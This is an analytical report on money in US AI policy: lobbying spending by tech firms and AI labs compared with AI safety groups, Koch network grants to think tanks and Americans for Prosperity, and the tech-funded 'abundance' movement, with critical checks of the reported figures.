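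Large technology companies lobby on many issues besides AI. Meta's filings for the last quarter of 2025 covered children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) listed content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy among the concerns of the five biggest technology companies.

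Counting lobbyists instead of dollars is one way around the single total. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen searched House disclosures for mentions of AI and related terms. In *Generative Influence*, it counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, or 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists and 168 per cent more than three years earlier. Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street* that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists, 91 were corporations or their trade groups.

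Moore also writes that the number of AI lobbyists rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same three years. If only 3,570 people lobbied on AI, the higher figure must include some of them more than once. It may include the same lobbyist once for each client or each quarter.

These counts are a better measure of how many organisations are interested in AI than of how hard each one lobbies on it, because a lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts the same as one who worked on nothing else. Issue One counted 86 lobbyists employed or hired by Meta in the second quarter of 2026. If the number was similar in 2025, roughly two thirds of Meta's lobbyists dealt with AI at some point that year, but that doesn't mean two thirds of its lobbying money went to AI.

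Searching the reports for particular policies works even less well. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier looked for filings on federal preemption of state AI rules and found that nearly all the results were irrelevant. Until mid-2025, lobbyists who wrote about preemption mostly meant the regulation of financial institutions. The reports also don't require lobbyists to say whether they supported or opposed a bill, so a search for an AI bill can return both supporters and opponents.

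Federal reports also don't cover work in state capitals. This matters for Chamber of Progress, whose 2024 tax return lists a director for its western region and another for state and local government affairs among its best-paid staff.

### What the companies spend

The figures below cover all federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. Figures through the first quarter of 2026 come from the two Axios reports and from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Figures for the second quarter come from Issue One.

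| Company | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google (Alphabet in Q2 2026) | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.4 | – | 1.25 |
| OpenAI | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 0.84 | 1.6 | 1.97 |

Meta spends by far the most on lobbying, but its spending is not rising. It reported $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), almost the same as a year before. Over the first three quarters of 2026 it spent about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025. Its total for 2025 was $26.29 million, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, a newsletter article that cites Bloomberg.

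Google's jump in lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 is probably smaller than it looks. The newsletter put Alphabet's lobbying for 2025 at $13.10 million, while Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack Up Victories* put it at $16.62 million. Issue One evidently counts something that Bloomberg leaves out, perhaps subsidiaries or outside firms, so its figure for one quarter isn't directly comparable with Axios's figure for the quarter before.

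Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest, roughly doubling between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent a record $3.17 million in the second quarter. Anthropic by itself spent more than Nvidia, but OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia.

Andreessen Horowitz is an investor rather than a developer, but it lobbies on a similar scale. Its quarterly lobbying spending first exceeded $1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to TheFly's *Meta tops tech lobbying spending in Q3, Axios reports*. OpenAI spent slightly less that quarter.

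The sharpest recent rise in lobbying spending was at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight's investigative newsroom, found that the three companies together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 per cent more than in the second quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

These percentages don't fit the figures in the table. They imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. For the third quarter of 2025, they imply $4.7 million, while Axios's figures add up to $3.8 million. POGO may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported to the companies' own reported totals. If so, it counted some money twice, because a company's total should already include what it pays outside firms.

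The trend is probably real, since POGO presumably used the same method for every quarter. The $7.5 million figure is less reliable. Comparing it with Issue One's $4.4 million suggests a 70 per cent rise in three months, but most of that comes from the difference between the two groups' methods.

The wider industry is growing more slowly. Issue One's group of 11 large companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. (A subheading in the analysis assigns the whole sum to April to June, but the amounts it itemises for those months come to only about $21.5 million.)

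Anthropic, one of the three companies in POGO's total, funds a campaign for AI safeguards, and POGO noted that some companies favour more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, nevertheless told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Not every dollar of Anthropic's lobbying should be counted as support for regulation, though, since an AI company also has ordinary commercial business in Washington, such as government contracts.

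### Checking the $105 million and the $310,000

People who argue that industry far outspends the AI safety movement often say that eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the largest AI safety lobbying nonprofit, spent $310,000.

The first figure is hard to trace but probably about right. Moore gave it without naming the eleven companies. The online version of the article in Sludge (2026) links the figure to an Axios page from January 2026, but Axios's story that month on the year-end filings gives a figure for each company's last quarter and no such annual total.

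Other figures give a total close to $105 million. Issue One found that eight companies (Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X) spent $71 million in 2025. Amazon spent another $17.9 million. If Apple and Anthropic spent as much in the first half of the year as in the second, they add about $14 million. The total for these eleven companies is then $103 million, or about $99 million with the lower figure for Alphabet. Moore may have had a different eleven in mind, but any similar list would give a similar total.

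Other totals for the year depend mainly on which companies they include. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech’s $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) puts technology lobbying at $109 million. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* defines the sector much more broadly and counts $314 million in three quarters. The $105 million covers all the companies' federal lobbying, not just their lobbying on AI. If Anthropic is among the eleven, the total also includes money from a company that supports safeguards.

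The $310,000 figure is plausible for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, but the fund may not have been the largest spender. Americans for Responsible Innovation reported $230,000 for a single quarter of 2024. If it kept up even 34 per cent of that pace in 2025, it spent more than the fund.

A third group, the Center for AI Policy, which has since closed, spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025 and $531,720 in total since the start of 2024, according to the lobbying tracker Legis1. At its second-quarter rate, it would have spent almost as much in a year as the supposed leader.

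The three groups together spent about $1.5 million a year by a generous estimate, based on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's figure for 2025 and the assumption that the other two spent at the quarterly rates above for a full year. Even that is far less than the technology companies spent. OpenAI's lobbying is much more likely than Meta's or Amazon's to be about AI. The company spent $2.99 million in 2025 by Issue One's count, nearly ten times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent but only about twice the estimate for all three groups.

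Lobbying is also a small part of what safety donors fund, because much of their money goes to charities. The biggest lobbying spender that supports safeguards is a company, Anthropic. It spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, more than the three nonprofits' estimated total for a whole year.

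## Foundation grants to the Koch network's institutions

Chamber of Progress names its members but not what each one pays. The Koch network's foundations disclose the exact amounts of their grants, but much less about their own donors and almost nothing about what the grants were for.

### How the money reaches the groups

Two of the network's main grant-making charities share an address in Arlington, Virginia. One is the Charles Koch Foundation, which Charles Koch chairs. It is funded by its own investments, with $759 million in assets at the end of 2024 and only $45,000 in gifts received that year. Its tax return (Form 990-PF) lists $64.1 million in grants, mostly to universities. None went directly to the Abundance Institute, the Mercatus Center, the Cato Institute or Americans for Prosperity (AFP). But more than a third of the money, $23.7 million, went to the George Mason University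 Foundation. The Mercatus Center is housed at George Mason, and the return does not show whether any of the grant was for Mercatus.

The other charity, Stand Together Trust, pools money from Koch and other donors and files under its legal name, The Seminar Network, Inc. According to Stand Together Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), it received $152.8 million in contributions in 2024 and made $132.5 million in grants. The Charles Koch Charitable Fund, another Koch foundation, gave it $63 million, and a sister charity, the Stand Together Foundation, gave it $50 million. Together they supplied 74 per cent of the contributions. The sources of the other $39.8 million are not public. The trust also withheld the sizes of the large gifts it received, which are usually public, saying they could identify the donors.

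Part of the money passes through donor-advised funds. A donor gives to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later. The sponsor then appears as the giver, and the donor need not be named anywhere. One such sponsor, National Philanthropic Trust, gave the Stand Together Foundation $106 million between 2020 and 2023, according to Grantable's *Stand Together Foundation*. That is 81 per cent of the grants to the foundation that Grantable found. The original donor could be Koch, one of his allies or several people. Money also moves the other way, as Stand Together Trust paid National Philanthropic Trust $2.7 million in 2024. Allied donors can also use such funds to give to a think tank without involving Stand Together. Donors Trust, a sponsor popular with conservative and libertarian donors, reports $286.1 million of programme spending in 2024 in its *Form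 990*.

AFP is a social welfare nonprofit and gets its money by a separate route. Civic Intelligence's *Americans for Prosperity*, a page on the Siviq site, puts its 2024 contributions at $215.4 million, with $14.4 million listed as "all other contributions" and the remaining $201 million in other categories. Kindora's *About Stand Together Chamber of Commerce*, a profile written for grant-seekers, lists a $121 million grant from that chamber to AFP, and Kindora's *Stand Together C4 Fund* lists $80 million from that fund, another sister organisation, for a total of $201 million. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but its dates seem to run a year late, since Grantable's *Americans for Prosperity* places the C4 Fund's last three grants in 2022 to 2024.

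Stand Together's political organisations therefore supplied about 90 per cent of AFP's $223.7 million revenue in 2024. The C4 Fund has given the chamber $200 million, so some of the chamber's grant to AFP may have come from the fund, and adding up every grant in the chain would count that money twice. Stand Together Chamber of Commerce's *Form 990* (2024) says that the chamber advances "its members' common interests", but the chamber doesn't have to name those members. The records tie AFP firmly to the Koch network, but they don't show how much of the money was Charles Koch's own.

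Americans for Prosperity (AFP) paid Stand Together Communications $55.9 million for media services in 2024, or 28 per cent of its spending. According to AFP's tax return, a substantial contributor to AFP holds a controlling stake in the firm.

### What four groups received and did on AI

The Abundance Institute, a young think tank in Utah, depends most clearly on a single charity. Its 2024 return, the only one that Civic Intelligence lists, shows revenue of $7.1 million. Stand Together Trust reported giving it $5.7 million that year, equal to 81 per cent of that revenue. The institute put AI and energy first when it formed a partnership with the University of Utah to influence policy, according to the university's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. Like AFP, it endorsed both the moratorium and Senator Cruz's later framework, whereas Cato endorsed only the moratorium.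 Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute has also held posts at Stand Together Trust and at the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a deregulatory think tank at Utah State University, according to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people. The two Koch charities gave that centre a combined $895,000 in 2024.

Cato, which Charles Koch helped found in the 1970s, received $1.9 million from the trust. But Cato takes in tens of millions of dollars a year, so it could do without the grant far more easily than the Abundance Institute could.

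Mercatus, whose revenue is also in the tens of millions, received only $71,730 directly from Stand Together Trust. Its best-known connection to federal AI policy is Dean Ball, a former fellow who became an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There he worked on the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 programme for speeding up AI. Ball has since joined the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank the trust supports. His career is an example of how easily people move between these institutions and government, but it doesn't mean that a Koch grant paid for any part of the plan.

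AFP is far larger than the Abundance Institute and works on far more issues. It had 616 employees in 2024 and spent $201.4 million, including $54.9 million on advertising. It also advised the administration on the Action Plan. According to SourceWatch's *Americans for Prosperity*, an entry in a wiki critical of the Koch network, AFP also does business as the Libre Initiative, which has its own entry on the moratorium list. AFP's return lists Libre's president among its staff. The list's 41 entries therefore include AFP twice.

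At least six of those entries received money from the Koch network in 2024. Besides the Abundance Institute, Cato, AFP and Libre, they include the American Enterprise Institute, with $1.3 million, and the National Association of Manufacturers, with $325,000. The trust also gave $297,400 to the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, and smaller sums to the technology policy groups TechFreedom and R Street. A grant of $325,000 doesn't determine the position on AI of a manufacturers' association with thousands of dues-paying members, but the Abundance Institute might not exist without its grant.

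### The documents behind DeSmog's report

In December 2025 the climate news site DeSmog published *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*, the most detailed account so far of the network's work on AI. The passages it quotes come from material that AFP and Koch, Inc. (formerly Koch Industries) wrote for outsiders: comments to federal bodies, a statement of support, a company news release and a petition form. DeSmog says it also reviewed strategy plans.

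The most important document is AFP's March 2025 comments to the National Coordination Office, which was then working on the AI Action Plan. Two AFP analysts, Faith Burns and James Czerniawski, objected to more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI, calling them "couched in fear of the technology". They argued that government should encourage innovation by "keeping itself out of the way". They also asked the administration to deregulate the power sector and "clear the red tape" that kept energy companies from supplying data centres. In May, AFP wrote to a federal working group on AI and energy and offered to help find "practical solutions".

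The Action Plan that followed in July promised to reject "radical climate dogma and bureaucratic red tape". AFP's Brent Gardner praised it in a statement on the White House website, alongside Meta, Chevron, Palantir, IBM and the Heritage Foundation.

The documents show what AFP wanted and that it asked for it openly, but they are much weaker evidence of its influence. The administration already favoured deregulation and fossil fuels, and dislike of "red tape" is too common among conservatives for its presence in both texts to show that one drew on the other. Praise for the plan is also a poor guide to a group's views on state laws, since Heritage praised it weeks after opposing the moratorium.

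DeSmog's claim about motive is an inference. It writes that the AI agenda "could ultimately profit Koch's traditional oil and gas business", which is plausible, but it quotes no document that gives this as a reason. AFP and Koch, Inc. did not respond to its questions. DeSmog also says that AFP spent more than $157 million to sway voters in the 2024 elections, but AFP reported $21.8 million of political spending on its tax return for that year. The larger figure presumably includes AFP's super PAC.

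### Commercial interest or conviction

Koch, Inc. stands to gain from an AI boom because it refines oil and transports natural gas, and data centres need large amounts of power. Ball said that building them would probably lead the United States to use more natural gas than it otherwise would have. In October 2025 the company announced that its real estate arm was moving into data centres in Chicago, Kansas City, Atlanta and other cities. It has also used AI software in its operations since at least 2020. The company funds the network's politics directly as well, and gave $25 million to AFP's super PAC in 2023.

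These interests explain AFP's requests on energy better than its opposition to state AI laws. Koch would gain directly from quicker permits for pipelines and power stations. But laws such as New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop advanced AI, and Koch is mainly a customer of and supplier to those companies. It would gain from preemption only indirectly, if lighter rules led to more AI and so more data centres.

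Stand Together Trust has a small financial stake in AI, so it is not an entirely disinterested donor on the subject. It owns 99.79 per cent of Trust Ventures AI Fund, an investment partnership, and put $4.5 million into it in 2024. At the end of that year its stake was worth $6.3 million, about 2 per cent of the trust's assets. Any profit would belong to the charity rather than to Koch, Inc., and the sum is too small to explain $132 million of grants.

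The alternative explanation is that the network opposes AI regulation because it opposes most regulation. AFP began in 2003 as a successor to an older free-market group, and it fought the Affordable Care Act, stimulus spending and carbon taxes long before Congress argued about AI. It expresses the same view of government in its comments on AI. The network has also disagreed with President Trump over tariffs, which suggests it does not simply follow the administration.

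That record is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because many of the rules that the network fought would have cost Koch money. A libertarian and an oil refiner would both oppose a carbon tax. AFP's position on an issue where conviction and self-interest conflict would be better evidence. For example, a subsidy for gas-fired power stations would help Koch, but a consistent libertarian would oppose it. AFP's campaign for the One Big Beautiful Bill does little to separate the two motives. AFP welcomed the bill's cuts to clean energy tax credits, as a libertarian should, but it also advertised the new oil and gas leases, which suit both motives.

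Internal records would be even better evidence. If grant proposals or board minutes discussed the benefits to Koch's businesses, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. The timing slightly favours conviction as the motive, because the trust was already paying most of the Abundance Institute's budget in 2024, before Koch announced its move into data centres. However, the company may have planned the move well before announcing it.

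The trust gave $220,000 in 2024 to the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group founded in 1994. On an event page that also lists Stand Together Trust, CDT says it works "to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age", with a focus on equity. A company seeking weaker rules on technology would be unlikely to choose such a group, so the grant suggests that Koch money is not always a sign of opposition to regulation.

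The trust could easily have made the grant out of conviction, since libertarians and civil liberties groups agree on much about free speech and government surveillance. A cynic could reply that $220,000 is a cheap way to look open-minded, given that the Abundance Institute received 26 times as much. Because the grant was for general operations, it is unclear from the record whether the trust cared about CDT's work on AI at all. CDT's example shows that a Koch grant is not enough to place a group on the pro-innovation side. Another example is RAND, a research institute that received $400,000 and studies catastrophic risks from AI among many other subjects.

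Conviction seems to explain the network's opposition to state AI laws better than commercial interest does, though commercial interest probably adds to its enthusiasm for the energy part of the agenda. Koch has seldom had to choose between the two motives on these issues.

### How much of the money paid for AI work

The Charles Koch Foundation listed "General operating support" as the purpose of every grant it made in 2024. Stand Together Trust listed "General Operating" for about 97 per cent of its grant money and an unexplained code, "KAP", for most of the rest. The Trust's award letters forbid grantees to use the money for lobbying or politics, but a group can spend the grant on research and pay its lobbyists from other funds. Neither charity records how much went to AI, so any figure for AI alone depends on an assumption about each recipient.

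Estimates of AI funding from the network's 2024 grants to the four groups, and to AFP's sister charity, the AFP Foundation, depend heavily on the assumed share of each group's work that concerned AI. For the Abundance Institute, a low estimate is half, since it named AI and energy as its first two subjects, and a high estimate is all of it. For Cato, Mercatus and the AFP Foundation, which cover dozens of subjects, 1 per cent and 10 per cent are reasonable limits.

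The low estimate for AFP itself is based on its payroll. AFP spent $60.4 million on 616 employees, or about $98,000 each. Two analysts signed the March 2025 comments. If both worked full-time on AI, they would cost about 0.1 per cent of AFP's budget. The high estimate treats AI as one of ten equal priorities.

| Recipient | Grants, 2024 | Low AI share | Low AI sum | High AI share | High AI sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
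| Abundance Institute | $5.72m | 50% | $2.86m | 100% | $5.72m |
| Cato, Mercatus and AFP Foundation | $2.71m | 1% | $0.03m | 10% | $0.27m |
| AFP | $201.00m | 0.1% | $0.20m | 10% | $20.10m |
| Total | $209.43m | | $3.09m | | $26.09m |

The high total is more than eight times the low one, and nearly all the difference comes from AFP. Without AFP, the range is $2.9 million to $6.0 million. Any estimate of the Koch network's AI spending therefore depends mostly on a guess about AFP. The table also leaves out the $23.7 million for the George Mason University Foundation. If all of that had gone to Mercatus, the high estimate would rise by $2.4 million.

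The low total is probably much closer to the truth for 2024, an election year in which Congress had not yet taken up the moratorium. AFP's share for 2025 was surely higher, but counting all of its largest known campaign that year would overstate it. In January, AFP pledged $20 million to renew the 2017 tax cuts, before lawmakers added the moratorium to the bill that renewed them. Counting that $20 million as spending on AI would nearly double the high estimate.

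## Think tanks funded by venture investors and technology founders

Stand Together Trust also supports the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank whose other donors include Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Coefficient Giving. Unlike the Koch foundations, think tanks that take money from investors and founders usually publish their donors' names but not how much each gave, and some publish neither.

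Where funding records are missing, critics often point to personal connections, such as a founder who chairs a board or a director who once lobbied for an AI company. Such a connection may be a reason to suspect a gift, but it isn't a record of one, so the table lists connections separately from recorded gifts.

| Institute | Latest budget figure | Documented technology money | Ties without a known gift | Position on AI rules |
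|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | About $20m revenue, 2025 | a16z, Y Combinator, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others, no amounts | – | None as an institution; staff want faster permits for data centres |
| Institute for Progress | $3.6m spending, 2024 | Patrick and John Collison, no amount; Good Ventures, at least $715,000 | – | Wants faster permits for data centres and their power supply |
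| Alliance for the Future | Not on its website | None named | Two board members run AI companies | Opposed California's SB 1047; backed the moratorium |
| Next American Era | Not announced | None named | President lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle | General deregulation; no AI policy in its launch plans |

### The Foundation for American Innovation

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs and relaunched under its current name in 2023. Its *About* page lists 36 corporate supporters and event sponsors. Seven are venture investors, including a16z, Lightspeed and the startup accelerator Y Combinator. The list also includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page gives no amounts or dates, and it doesn't separate companies that pay for research from companies that sponsored an event. FAI's 2025 gala alone had more than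 45 sponsors.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is more open about its totals. *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026), citing unaudited figures, reports that revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025. Industry and venture capital supplied 31 per cent of the 2025 total, or about $6.2 million, which is more than FAI's revenue from all sources the year before. Foundations and other nonprofits gave 56 per cent and individuals 13 per cent.

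The 31 per cent includes some money from outside the technology industry, since ExxonMobil and the electricity utility Southern Company are among FAI's corporate supporters. It also leaves out some founders' money that reaches FAI through foundations such as Coefficient Giving, which spends a Facebook co-founder's fortune. FAI also lists DonorsTrust, whose donor-advised funds can conceal the original giver, and FAI's individual donors have chosen to remain anonymous.

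More than 150 donors gave to FAI in 2025, with a median gift of $25,000 and an average of $145,000. The half who gave the least therefore contributed about $2 million at most, or a tenth of the total. A company on the donor page could be in either half.

Two foundations publish their grants to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). The Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation* lists $1.7 million over two years for a project on reforming the federal government, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* lists $165,000 for a podcast. Neither grant was for AI policy, although AI is one of FAI's four largest programmes by funding.

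FAI generally takes no positions as an institution, and its staff may disagree with each other in public. That alone could explain why it isn't on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of moratorium supporters. Its staff have made their views on energy clear. Thomas Hochman, its infrastructure director, told a House committee that environmental review had "constrained" the building of data centres, and FAI's blog later said that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan reflected many of his recommendations. The Revolving Door Project (RDP), a progressive watchdog that tracks corporate influence on government, collected both statements. They concern how quickly companies can build data centres, so they don't show whether FAI's staff think states should be allowed to require safety reports from AI developers.

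### The Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation policy. Its early donors included Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, according to *Institute for Progress*, a wiki page on the effective altruism site EA Forum. The page doesn't state how much they gave, but it lists $1.6 million from Coefficient Giving and $480,000 from the Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed. Both of these philanthropies also funded AI safety. Another early donor was Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that the economist Tyler Cowen started with money from the investor Peter Thiel.

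Cause IQ lists $715,000 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Good Ventures pays for many of the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends, so this sum may overlap with the $1.6 million. The largest of these gifts with a published amount came from AI safety donors. The Collisons may have given more, but no published figure shows whether they did.

IFP's revenue fell from $8.2 million in 2023 to $1.1 million in 2024, according to Cause IQ and Siviq, while its spending rose from $3.1 million to $3.6 million. It probably received several years of support in 2023 and recorded it all that year, as nonprofits often must. Its spending is a better guide to its size, and by that measure it is much smaller than FAI.

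IFP's AI papers in RDP's collection call for gigawatt-scale computing clusters, much shorter environmental permitting and federal help with new kinds of nuclear and geothermal power. Like FAI, IFP backed the SPEED Act, a permitting bill that OpenAI and the American Petroleum Institute also supported. IFP is not on the list of moratorium supporters either.

### Groups with connections but no named donors

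Of the four institutes, Alliance for the Future has the clearest position and some of the least visible funding. According to its *About Us*, it formed to "oppose the escalating panic around AI". It endorsed the moratorium, and in 2024 it campaigned against SB 1047, the California bill on the most expensive AI models. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* found several false claims in the group's appeal to supporters, including one that the bill would create a division with "police powers".

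The group's website lists no donors. Two of its three board members run AI companies. One of them, Guillaume Verdon, leads the hardware startup Extropic and is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that opposes AI regulation. The third board member, Jon Askonas, is a senior fellow at FAI. Verdon has commercial and ideological reasons to favor light regulation, but they aren't evidence that Extropic or its investors fund the group. Askonas's position at FAI doesn't mean that FAI's donors fund it, either.

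Cheri Bustos, a former Democratic congresswoman from Illinois, launched Next American Era in February 2026 as a social welfare nonprofit, a type of group that doesn't have to disclose its donors. Axios' *Centrist Dems strike back with new group* (2026) reported that the group would run issue ads during the midterms and the 2028 campaign but would not endorse candidates. Its main goals are less red tape, simpler regulation and support for workforce training.

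Henry Burke pointed out in the Revolving Door Project's *The AI Lobbyist Starting An Abundance Nonprofit* (2026) that Bustos had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle. He acknowledged that the group's funders were unknown, but wrote that "it seems safe to assume" they might be billionaires friendly to AI. That assumption isn't safe, because Bustos's other clients included a cryptocurrency group, an Illinois utility and a Nigerian oil company, any of which would support the same guess about a different industry.

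*The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a New Republic essay by Burke's colleague Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, calls Oracle and OpenAI the biggest clients in Bustos's portfolio. The figures it gives are each company's total lobbying spending in 2025, over $11 million for Oracle and just under $3 million for OpenAI. They don't show how much either company paid Bustos's firm or gave to Next American Era.

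The same essay notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, chairs the Cicero Institute, another think tank. As chairman he has probably donated to Cicero, but the role alone doesn't prove it, and Cicero did not join Lonsdale's allies on the moratorium list. His own view of AI regulation is easier to establish, because SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) named him among the first backers of the Leading the Future network.

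### The argument that technology money steers "abundance"

The Revolving Door Project (RDP) sees many of these institutes as parts of one movement, named after *Abundance*, a 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. The book argues that accumulated rules and procedures stop the United States from building enough housing, energy and infrastructure. RDP published a report on the movement's funders when the movement met in Washington in September 2025. In *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), RDP's director, Jeff Hauser, said that wealthy interests were attaching a "stale political agenda" to a fashionable idea. A joint report by RDP and the Open Markets Institute also criticised the movement's policies and warned of further corporate consolidation.

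Its argument about AI starts with who funds the movement, and much of the money does come from technology fortunes. John Arnold, a former energy trader who sits on Meta's board, funds the movement through Arnold Ventures. Renaissance Philanthropy, another supporter, started with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Chamber of Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance, two trade associations whose members include a16z, sponsored the 2025 conference.

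RDP's figures are less reliable than its list of names. The New Republic essay says that Patrick Collison gave $60 million, half of Coefficient Giving's Abundance and Growth Fund. But *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (Berger and Reid, 2025) says that Good Ventures committed $60 million, that other private funders matched it, and that Collison contributed an amount it does not specify.

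The largest figure comes from leaked fundraising documents by Zack Rosen, who founded the housing group California YIMBY and the Abundance Network. The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026), also by Gyauch-Lewis, reported that Rosen claimed $260 million a year in one of them: $120 million from Arnold, $100 million from the former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and $40 million from Moskovitz. Rosen confirmed that the documents were genuine but said the total was an estimate, Arnold's figure was wrong and actual grants were "probably closer to $40M".

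Rosen had an obvious reason to exaggerate the figure to donors and perhaps a reason to understate it to a critic. Public commitments support the lower number. Coefficient Giving's fund is spending $120 million over three years, and the Recoding America Fund, which also supports the movement, is spending $120 million over six. Together they are spending $60 million a year, not the $64 million in the article. The pitch may also have attributed other donors' money to Moskovitz, since $40 million a year is the whole of Coefficient Giving's fund and Good Ventures had committed only half of that.

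Much of this money funds work unrelated to AI. California YIMBY, for example, campaigns for housing. According to the documents, Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz, Collison and the technology founder Ken Duda supply over 80 per cent of its funding.

The Revolving Door Project (RDP) also argues that the abundance movement's policies suit the AI industry. Jerusalem Demsas, a journalist at *The Argument*, a magazine sympathetic to abundance, replied that developers have little trouble building data centres and that the bills "core abundance groups" work on have nothing to do with data centres. RDP has the better evidence on this point. Its *An Argument with The Argument* (2026) cited Hochman's testimony and pointed out that Inclusive Abundance, one of the movement's main organising groups, had made AI one of its five core policy areas and left out transit.

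But most of the statements RDP has gathered are about electricity, permits and land. A supporter of strict safety rules for AI models could agree with nearly all of them. RDP's best example of a group that wants to block state AI laws is the Abundance Institute, which gets most of its funding from Stand Together Trust. Cato, the American Enterprise Institute and Americans for Prosperity, all on Inclusive Abundance's list of organisations, also backed the moratorium, though Inclusive Abundance itself did not sign. But these three groups opposed most regulation long before anyone used the label "abundance" for that position.

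Third, Gyauch-Lewis questions the donors' motives. She accepts that many people in the movement sincerely care about housing, but doubts that so many billionaires are giving mainly to lower working people's rents, when other industries give far less. That suspicion is reasonable, but founders who have spent their careers building technology may simply believe that more of it would be good for everyone, and they have more money than most people to act on their beliefs. As with Koch, either motive would lead to much the same gifts.

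Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that helped organise the conferences, has answered RDP twice. In the 2025 conference speech, Trembath (2025) called the movement "bottom-up" and said its members "found each other". Breakthrough was nearly 20 years old by then, and the Federation of American Scientists, another host, was 80. In an earlier reply, Trembath had described RDP's case as little more than a list of donors and said that progressive advocacy groups depend on large philanthropies too. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that either kind of group is independent.

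These organisations are too old to have been created to serve the AI boom. But a coalition of think tanks, philanthropists and investors is not "bottom-up". Rosen's documents include complaints of "elite abdication" and calls for business leaders to take a larger role in politics. Donors could decide which parts of the movement grew even if nobody orchestrated it.

RDP concludes that the money steers the movement, but to support that it would also need to show that an institute changed its position or dropped a subject after a gift. Its essays mostly cite shared donors and shared views. They also contain an example that suggests the money doesn't always steer what gets published, since Gyauch-Lewis praised *The Argument* for publishing good criticism of Silicon Valley even though Arnold, Collison and Coefficient Giving fund it.

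### Institutes with money from both sides

RDP criticises Moskovitz as a Facebook billionaire behind a deregulatory movement, while pro-innovation groups criticise him as a billionaire behind the campaign to regulate AI. Both descriptions are partly true, because Coefficient Giving funds both kinds of work through separate programmes. When it announced its abundance fund, it blamed the growth of regulation for "artificially creating scarcity". The examples in the announcement are in areas such as housing, energy, clinical trials and occupational licensing, and it includes no proposal to loosen rules on AI.

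The fund took over Coefficient Giving's existing work on innovation policy, which had distributed over $20 million since 2021 and included founding support for IFP. Any later grants to IFP would probably come from the fund. FAI's donor page lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on catastrophic risks, but not which programmes paid or what the money was for. It could have gone to permitting reform or to AI safety. Alliance for the Future names no donors, and Next American Era's launch plans named none, so the public record doesn't rule out AI safety money for either group, though it seems unlikely for Alliance for the Future.

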